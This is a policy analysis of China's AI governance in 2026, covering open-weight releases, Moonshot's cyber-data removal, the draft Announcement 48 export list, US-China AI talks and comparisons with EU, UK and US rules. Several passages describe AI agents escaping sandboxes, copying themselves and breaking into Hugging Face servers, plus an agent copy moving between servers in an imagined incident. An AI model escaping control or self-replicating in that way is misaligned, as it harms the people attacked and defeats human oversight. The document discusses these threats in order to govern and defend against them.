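The most common argument for openness is that it spreads Chinese technology. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that people who build on Alibaba's free Qwen models may later buy Chinese cloud services. A shortage of advanced chips also makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve users while training their next models, and free downloads help because people who download a model use their own chips. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open models widen the market for Chinese-made chips and carry Chinese technical standards to developing countries.

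Another reason is independence from American suppliers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using some of Anthropic's most advanced models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Washington can't cut off an open-weight model that a foreign user has already installed on their own computers. In a paper submitted to a United Nations body on cybersecurity, Chinese diplomats argued more generally that every country should be free to choose its own digital technology, according to Colville's *China's "Digital Sovereignty" Push Against US Tech; Anthropic's Safety Trap; Kimi-K3 Kerfuffle*.

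Developers have mixed feelings about open release. Technicians at Moonshot told The Strategist in May that the research team favoured open source, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. If open release stops paying, companies may close their best models for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Do open weights make attacks more likely?

The danger depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, the most powerful open models lag by about 15% in performance and could keep catching up. In July 2026, AI Under Heaven cited estimates that a Chinese laboratory could be as little as four months from building a model like Mythos, which Anthropic had kept out of general release.

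Even a delay of a few months helps defenders. When a closed model gains a new ability to find flaws in software, its developer can restrict access while software makers fix what it finds. By the time anyone can download a model with the same ability, many of the easiest targets should be gone. But many organisations take longer than a few months to update old software, and an attacker can look for the ones that haven't.

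Moonshot argues that open models help these organisations by letting more of them inspect and secure their own systems, including older systems that get little attention. This is a good argument in cybersecurity, where the skill used to find a vulnerability also helps to fix it. Another advantage is that a bank or a ministry can run an open model without sending its code to a foreign company.

The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. A model that helps someone grow a pathogen doesn't also produce a vaccine and deliver it to the public. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough that they could do real harm. He works for a company that publishes models, so he has little reason to exaggerate.

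Özcan and colleagues want to keep open models but make them safer through technical safeguards, new standards and a better-prepared society. They argue that governments from Brussels to Beijing promote open AI while leaving its risks largely unaddressed.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3

Moonshot tried one such safeguard in October 2026. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's initial training text and later training exercises, while keeping its general coding skills. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

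Moonshot compared the model with a similar version that had no such measures, on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's cyber test |
|---|---|
| Similar version without the measures | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The measures doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still outperformed its predecessor. General coding ability probably accounts for much of the improvement, since a model that codes well can often find ways to break software.

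Removing material has one clear advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and a user can recover it with some retraining. A user of K3.1 Pro would first have to supply what Moonshot removed. A capable hacker could do this, since much writing about hacking is public, but it would take more work.

Moonshot's aim also allows it to publish any model that falls just short of the best closed models, if the "absolute frontier" includes them. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that K3.1 Pro scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. Anthropic can monitor how customers use Mythos 5 and cut them off, but Moonshot gave up that option for K3.1 Pro when the weights became public on 4 November.

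Z.ai used a different method for GLM-5.3 in August, giving vetted security partners access before it published the weights. RANE reports that the earlier GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. Before the open-weight release of GLM-5.3, Z.ai also carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson. The method gives defenders a head start, but only on the flaws that Z.ai and its partners look for, and only if the owners fix them in time. It doesn't address flaws in software written after the release.

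A developer could both weaken the model's hacking ability and then warn the owners of any systems it can still break into. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and in November Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

Ding and Anderson connect these steps with the export rules the government had just proposed. The proposal can't fully explain Moonshot's steps, because the company announced K3.1 Pro about a week later, and a company has to remove material from its training data long before launch. But Moonshot may have seen the rules coming. Officials had been discussing possible export limits with AI companies since at least early July, and RANE says the talks covered both open and closed models.

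### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. It would prohibit the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Six of the AI technologies would be prohibited from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

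The table follows the English summary in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Area | Export prohibited | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; weights, source code and other core technology of leading models |
| **Cyberattacks** | AI that writes and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical systems | AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities |
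| **Agents** | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Agents above set levels of skill in planning, using tools or working together |
| **Detection and language** | Very accurate systems for checking whether data crossing China's borders is fake | Other deepfake detectors; hiding data in images and video; voice recognition; translation of Chinese and minority languages |
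| **Hardware** | None | Some designs for AI and memory chips; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

"Core data" is information whose leak could do especially serious harm to political security, the economy or social order. "Important data" is the category below it.

A model counts as leading if its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train it, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold.

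The ranking test is the vaguest. The draft doesn't name the leaderboards, and the rankings can be based on overall performance, skill in a particular field, number of uses, training efficiency or safety. A fairly weak model could therefore need a licence if it ranks among the ten safest in the world.

The malware item is the most important for severe risks. According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, it covers AI that is good at escaping from sandboxes (closed test environments), copying itself and writing malicious code. A system out of human control could use the first two abilities. But it is unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that happens to have these skills. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think this may depend on whether a system mainly targets sensitive uses, which would exempt most chatbots.

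None of the AI items concerns biological or chemical weapons. The biomedicine part of the same draft would ban exports of methods for altering dangerous microbes, including gain-of-function techniques, which can make a pathogen more harmful. The ministries evidently had dangerous biology in mind, but they did not list AI that could help someone do such work.

### The register

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This requirement applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. It also covers exports that were already under way when it took effect. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

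ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a register of this kind. It links the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new rules, they could stop a similar sale on export-control grounds, even if the company had already moved its headquarters abroad.

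### Does publishing weights count as an export?

Open-sourcing a model counts as an export under the draft if the model is on the restricted list. In its answers to reporters, the commerce ministry lists open-sourcing among the technology exports that would get an automatic licence, and promises that companies could essentially export as soon as they report. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls, so the rules would apply to a model's first release but not to later copies.

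| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Not a technology export |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | Not a technology export |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
| By receiving the weights as a customer | Export that needs a licence |
| By downloading published weights | Export with an automatic licence |

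The last two rows are a strange combination. A developer would need an ordinary licence to give its weights to one foreign hospital under a contract limiting how the hospital may use them, but would automatically get a licence to give the same weights to everyone in the world.

Automatic licences may also take longer than their name suggests. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for issuing them for technology exports. For imported goods, they usually take ten working days. A two-week delay would inconvenience developers, but nobody has said that officials would use the time to check whether a model is dangerous.

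Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies. If officials decided that a model fell under the malware ban, its developer could not lawfully publish the weights once the list took effect. This gives companies a good reason to weaken their models' hacking capabilities. But because public technology is exempt, companies also have a reason to publish quickly, before the list is final. ChinaTalk raises this possibility for models above the size threshold. Safety would suffer if a developer cut its tests short to meet the deadline.

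So far, registration does not seem to have stopped open releases. On 20 October, four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running AI models more efficiently. Two days later, an account run by the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. These examples look chosen to reassure the industry, parts of which had warned regulators that controls would slow innovation and adoption abroad.

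### Safety, protection or leverage?

The commerce ministry presents the AI items mainly as a safety measure. Its spokesperson said that such technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure and would be dangerous in the hands of non-state or malicious groups, and that controls would help keep AI under human control. The malware ban fits this explanation well, but much of the rest does not. Chip designs and translation software for minority languages pose no obvious danger of catastrophe, and a serious safety measure would be unlikely to give automatic approval to open-weight releases, the only kind that nobody can reverse.

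A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 argues that China, which used to worry about foreigners cutting off its supplies, now leads in some fields and is using the list to protect that lead. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, published by the state-run Global Times, makes a related complaint that American funds press Chinese start-ups to leave the country, including an AI video company that moved its whole team to the United States. This reading explains the chips, the solar panels and the rule on foreign control. But it has the same difficulty with open weights, since a government that wanted to protect a model's design would not let every competitor have it.

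The list could also help China bargain with Washington. HK01 says China now has leverage of its own against American chip controls. China set a precedent in 2020 when it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). China has since imposed and suspended other export controls. In November 2026 it extended its suspension of controls on gallium and other minerals bound for the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). The commerce ministry says the AI list does not target any country.

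For open weights, Colville's explanation is the most convincing. He thinks the priority is to monitor releases rather than obstruct them, but that the ministries have also gained a power they could later use to delay or block one. This would explain why open releases need a licence but would get it automatically. Concordia AI likewise concluded that the rules would not end open-weight releases in China. Officials could also use this power for safety, by refusing to license a model that had failed a test for dangerous capabilities, but the draft does not set such a test for ordinary open releases.

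### Still a draft

Public comment closed on 15 November. In early December 2026 the final list had not appeared, and law firms were calling the additions a proposal. In *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, Yulchon expected the ministries to settle the scope after the comments.

Until they do, the register is the only new obligation. It mainly records who is exporting the technology, who will receive it, what it is for and how much the deal is worth, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The developer of a model that anyone can download can't know most of this information.

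## China's proposals for global rules and its AI talks with the United States

Three weeks before China's commerce ministry published its draft export list, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Washington to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Until then, China had mostly pursued diplomacy on AI risks through multilateral proposals aimed largely at developing countries, starting with the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023.

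### A safety institute that tests nothing

After the Bletchley summit, the United Kingdom and the United States set up government institutes to test frontier models, and foreign observers repeatedly asked where China's equivalent was. In February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its main job as representing China in international discussions. It also advises the government.

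The members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. Unlike them, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also a member, has had little to do with AI. Like CAICT, it is under the industry ministry, and it supports trade associations and military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest it may handle administration, or argue for economic development among members who worry about safety.

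Tsinghua is the centre of the network, and the association uses a Tsinghua address and phone number. Its best-known experts are Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. The association's official status was unclear for several months, until Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the NDRC, said in July 2025 that several institutions had established it with government support. Concordia AI calls this the first public confirmation by an official.

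The British and American institutes are government bodies that test models with their developers, for instance for dangerous biological or cyber skills. CnAISDA can put a foreign official in touch with people at Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT who may have tested a Chinese model, but it has no evident power to make a developer hand over a model. The strongest testers among its members may not have that power either. In the essay collection *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the technology analyst Paul Triolo finds little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab can legally demand access to other companies' models before release.

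CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, and Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing bodies. Singer and colleagues point out that a network spares the Chinese government from choosing one institution over its rivals. They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to be represented in global discussions, although many of the experts involved seem sincerely worried about catastrophe.

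Triolo is more impressed. He argues that looking for a single Chinese institute may have been a mistake, because Shanghai AI Lab now builds much of the testing infrastructure while groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for. This is a sensible way to organise research, but China would still need a body that can delay a release.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

The World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai every July, is China's main AI event. In 2025 it produced a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals for international cooperation. The safety measures, as Concordia AI summarises them, are more concrete than anything in the 2023 Initiative:

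- shared platforms for safety tests, with results that other countries would recognise
- a global framework for exchanging information about threats
- risk assessments and emergency response
- ways to trace misuse
- compliance rules and safety guidelines for open-source communities
- more research on making models safe and understandable

Mutual recognition would be the most useful of these and the hardest. If a laboratory in Shanghai found that a model gives no real help with biological weapons, a regulator in Brazil could accept that result without repeating the test, which matters for a country with few testers of its own. But the regulator would need to know what the laboratory asked the model, how hard the laboratory tried to get around the safeguards and where it set the pass mark. The regulator might also want to recognise only part of a Chinese certificate, leaving out CAICT's political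 tests.

The plan came out under the conference's name rather than directly from the central government. Concordia AI could not identify any government body responsible for carrying it out.

It also backed two planned United Nations bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin writes in the WAIC collection that it received more than 1,500 submissions, and that most of those from non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building their own AI capacity. China's other big proposal of July 2025 appeals to those governments.

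### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the 2025 conference. The plan then consisted of little more than a tentative headquarters in Shanghai and three broad aims, which were to cooperate on innovation, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinate governance better. A vice-minister of foreign affairs invited other countries to help design the organisation.

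On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Graylin lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Serbia among the reported founders. No major Western democracy joined. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November.

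The announced benefits are mostly access and training. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres for Southeast Asia and the African Union. Graylin describes WAICO as an initiative for infrastructure and capacity.

Graylin describes two ways to interpret WAICO. One is competitive: China wants a parallel institution that can set standards and make poorer countries dependent on Chinese technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. The other is complementary: WAICO would do much the same work as the AI fund that Guterres has proposed, so the two could join up. Graylin thinks the competitive interpretation is right about China's intentions, but the complementary one is right about what WAICO will do. He advises Western governments to take part as observers and in technical work on evaluation standards.

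Whichever reading is correct, WAICO's influence on catastrophic risks is limited because it can't set terms for American developers while the United States stays out. It could still help in countries where people download Chinese open-weight models and no local institution knows how to test them, if some of those 5,000 people learn to evaluate models as well as use them.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

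The day after the signing, Xi gave his first keynote in WAIC's nine-year history. The speech had four themes, all of which involved openness. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, summarises them in the same collection as openness and shared development, safety and controllability, cultural diversity, and global governance by consensus.

In the speech in which he spoke of loss of control, Xi also divided the dangers of AI into "internal" and "external" ones. Loke thinks this overlaps with the Western distinction between the risk that AI systems escape control or pursue the wrong goals and the risk that people misuse them. Triolo calls the speech's safety passages groundbreaking, and quotes a leading AI safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me".

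Graylin attended the same conference but formed a different impression. His contacts close to the regulators still used "safety" to mean security and control of information. Developers treated safety as a compliance matter and gave little priority to loss of control. He concluded that Beijing was unlikely to take up proposals about runaway AI and more likely to cooperate against criminals and terrorists.

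Both impressions can be accurate, because a leader's speech takes time to change what regulators check. But Graylin's forecast already looks a little too pessimistic, because version 3.0 of TC260's Framework and the CAC's warning about escaping models both followed within two months.

### From Geneva to New York

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

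The nuclear statement was easy to accept because neither government wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot check whether either government is complying. The statement was still valuable because it named a specific decision, which most later statements on AI have not done.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, but their governments did not hold an AI dialogue until September, during the eighth round of trade talks in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the "first dialogue", but that is true only of talks under the trade mechanism.

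Attaching AI to the trade talks helps because He Lifeng and Bessent are senior, meet often, and have direct access to their leaders. But it also means that either side could hold up discussion of AI safety, tariffs or chips to get its way on one of the other subjects.

### The Washington summit, in two versions

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government then published its own account. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the White House fact sheet. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, which covers the Foreign Ministry's statements, report the Chinese version.

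| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the technology** | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence"; China "respects" the American wording |
| **Dialogue** | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits |
| **Next meeting** | By November | In November |
| **Incidents** | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |

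The two versions match on substance, which is unusual and somewhat significant. The dispute over the name shows how Beijing handles Trump's claims about what Xi has accepted. Trump said Xi seemed to like the new term. China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said that all parties could seek consensus as the technology develops.

The leaders' remarks differed more than the documents did. Xi said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he also said he saw no reason to open up American AI to China while the United States led by at least a year.

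Beijing also made clear that it did not see a deal with the United States as a substitute for global rules. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel when a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### What the incident channel still needs

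Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz noted that it was unclear in September what kind of incident would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent had mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber or biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible subjects for the talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

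The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been a difficult case. The United States could have called it a domestic matter, since both OpenAI's agents and the victim were American, but agents that have escaped onto the internet can attack servers in China as easily as servers in the United States. China was also involved through the defence. Loke recounts that the defenders used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 after an American model refused to help.

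In another version of the imagined blackout, the agent's copy is on an American server. If the trade negotiators also ran the channel, the CAC would have to notify He Lifeng's staff, who would call the US Treasury, which would have to find someone able to shut down the server. The copy might move again in the meantime. A direct line between technical teams, with the political leaders informed at the same time, would be quicker.

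A proposal from a session at WAIC could fill some of these gaps. It called for shared categories of incident, a common reporting format, and thresholds for what counts as urgent. It was modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded to keep encounters between their navies from escalating, even though the navies did not trust each other. Graylin considers the proposal the clearest practical idea he heard at the conference. Two countries can use the same reporting format without sharing laws or trusting each other.

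The harder problem is that reporting an escape shows a rival what the developer's models can do and that its security failed. Chinese developers are already reluctant to disclose such things at home. American companies have their own reasons not to inform Beijing, and Trump's remarks about not opening up are unlikely to encourage them to do so. A narrow duty would have the best chance of working. Each side would warn the other when a system has reached, or is likely to reach, computers on the other's territory, and would say how to recognise it. The warning need not describe how the model works.

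### Shenzhen, and the dialogue planned for November

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting would move the dialogue forward. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods would go well beyond a hotline, which is useful only after something has gone wrong.

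Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives Xinhua's account, in which Xi called on the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese statement did not mention limits on military systems, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement Bessent described.

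If Bessent's account is right, the understanding covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement but is much vaguer, because very different rules could all keep a human "involved". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve an operation and leave the rest to the machine.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when negotiators would start on them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was a change of tone from September, but at the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that week, he had also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

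United Daily News reported that the dialogue between officials was due on 27 November and that preparations were running through the trade mechanism. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had raised much the same subject, so it would be a plausible agenda item.

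By 1 December the two governments were trading accusations again. The United States had warned its companies about new Chinese regulations, and China's commerce ministry replied that American "bullying" was the real source of risk. Its examples included new American limits on renting computing power abroad and on advanced semiconductors, which it said were meant to hold back Chinese AI, according to HK01. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, Sky News Arabia reports.

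### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in developing advanced models. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea, but Trump dismissed it, saying that China must not take the lead, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

Beijing did not take up the proposal either. When reporters asked about the American warnings, a Foreign Ministry spokesman referred them to TC260's new Framework, a plan for managing risks while development continues. Trump wrote before the Washington summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. He is an unreliable source on Chinese positions, as the episode over the name showed, but Xi's remarks give no reason to doubt him on this point. Xi spoke of developing AI and keeping it under control,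 and the agreed dialogue covers both risks and benefits.

Chinese experts' and developers' objections to American safety policy help explain why a slowdown has so little appeal in China. Several people told Graylin in Shanghai that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories that are short of chips skimp on testing. This argument is partly self-serving, as a laboratory with more chips might well use them to train a bigger model. But it has some basis, because evaluations do use computing power and the American government is asking for trust while tightening its chip restrictions.

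A pause by both countries would also preserve any American lead. If the United States is a year ahead, as Trump claims, and both countries stop for two years, China will still be a year behind and will have lost two years in which it might have caught up. China would gain if only the leader slowed down, but no American president would agree to that. A third option is to tie the limit to what a model can do, so that nobody trains or releases a system beyond some dangerous level of ability until it has passed agreed tests. That would bind the leader first and the follower only when it reached the same level. A Chinese government that worried about the risks but refused to be kept in second place should find this much easier to accept than a pause.

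### Is Beijing negotiating in good faith?

Graylin fairly summarises the sceptics' case, which is that China would give up little by doing what it offers, while Washington would give up a lot by granting what China wants. The most frequent request he heard in Shanghai was to take Chinese companies off American sanctions and export-control lists. China's safety rules also remain centred on information, and a deal could lend respectability to censorship. The findings of Singer and colleagues on CnAISDA further support the sceptics, since by mid-2025 China had joined the international discussion without requiring rigorous tests of frontier models at home.

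The other view is that Chinese leaders take the dangers seriously but won't accept terms that would keep China behind the United States. Loke roughly holds this view. She argues that the two countries face similar and growing risks and, as the leading AI powers, have the most to lose from unsafe development. Xi's speech and the recent warnings from the CAC fit this view, although speeches and warnings are easy to make. Each country also mistrusts the other. The Chinese experts Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word.

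Graylin agrees with the sceptics about China's motives but rejects their conclusion that deals are pointless. He thinks a deal is worth having if it improves on the current situation and gives each side something it can check.

China's lack of interest in a slowdown doesn't show whether its concern for safety is sincere. A government acting in bad faith would refuse to slow down, but so would a sincere one that feared being locked into second place. Useful evidence has to come from cases where the effect on safety can be separated from the effect on national rank.

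| What to watch | If Beijing is not serious | If it is serious but guards its position |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | It stays silent, or reports only foreign failures | It reports escapes from its own laboratories |
| **Price of cooperation** | It wants chips or delisting in return for sharing warnings | It shares warnings freely and bargains over limits on development |
| **Limits tied to dangerous abilities** | It refuses these as well as a pause | It negotiates over the tests and thresholds |
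| **Rules at home** | Weapons and loss-of-control tests stay voluntary | It makes them compulsory without waiting for Washington |

The last row is probably the most telling, because compulsory tests would add expense and delay for Chinese developers without winning anything from the United States. Outsiders could also check it without access to secret talks, since companies would have to see the rule to comply with it.

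The third row depends on the US government, because nobody can learn how China would respond to limits on AI systems with dangerous abilities until a US administration proposes such limits and accepts that they would apply to American companies first.

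## How China compares with the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Compulsory tests of AI models for weapons and loss-of-control dangers would be good evidence that Beijing is serious about severe risks, but of the other three powers, only the European Union (EU) has anything close to them. It requires developers of the most capable models to look for these dangers. The US federal government and the United Kingdom test models only when the developer agrees. California, home to some of the largest AI companies, has a law that requires more of developers than any federal rule does.

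### Seven questions

The table shows the position in early December 2026 and leaves out drafts and proposals.

| | China | US federal government | California | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Generative AI services for the public | Models with advanced cyber skills, if the developer takes part | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations | No legal category |
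| **Severe risks to assess** | None in the filing test | None required | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own method | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation | None required |
| **Who tests** | The developer, then the CAC | Government testers, by agreement | The developer | The developer; the EU's AI Office can also run tests | The AI Security Institute, by agreement |
| **Who sees the results** | The CAC | The government and the developer | The public, in part; the state gets confidential summaries | The AI Office | The government and the developer; the institute publishes some |
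| **Incident reports** | From network operators, within 1 to 4 hours | No general duty | From developers, within 15 days | From developers, for serious incidents | No duty specific to AI |
| **Can the state stop a release?** | Yes, for public services | No licensing, but export controls can have that effect | No | Yes | No |
| **Penalties** | Suspension; fines of up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | None for declining tests | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

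### What developers must look for

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce dangers of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among these dangers. These providers must also attack their own models in tests, report serious incidents and secure the models against intruders.

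The Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train a model. California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>, as is the one in China's draft export list. The largest Chinese model as of October 2026 had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the European duties would apply to it if its developer offered it in Europe, but California's would not.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives a method for testing a model for risks such as loss of control, which the Act doesn't explain. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a safety framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests its models against those limits and reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft,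 Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies outside the code still have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them.

On paper this is similar to the red lines in Shanghai AI Lab's Frontier Framework, but a Chinese developer can ignore that framework without breaking any rule.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires less. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but they choose their own methods and limits. A risk counts as catastrophic if it involves chemical or biological weapons, at least 50 deaths, or theft or damage worth over $1 billion, according to CalMatters' *Newsom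 orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

SB 53 covers risks from developers' internal use of frontier models, which China's filing system does not. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in that use, according to the California Legislature's digest.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 deals only with AI models' cyber skills. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to build a classified test of what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order's testing provisions don't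 mention biological weapons or loss of control.

### Who does the testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body within the US Commerce Department, evaluates biological and chemical risks as well as cyber skills. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so all five major American laboratories now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

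Developers often give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so its testers can see what a model would do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. Chinese officials also get an account without an AI service's extra moderation, but they mostly use it to check content.

CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its budget is $10 million a year. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Being closer to the president could bring it money and influence, but could also make it harder for the centre to report that a politically favoured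 company's model is dangerous.

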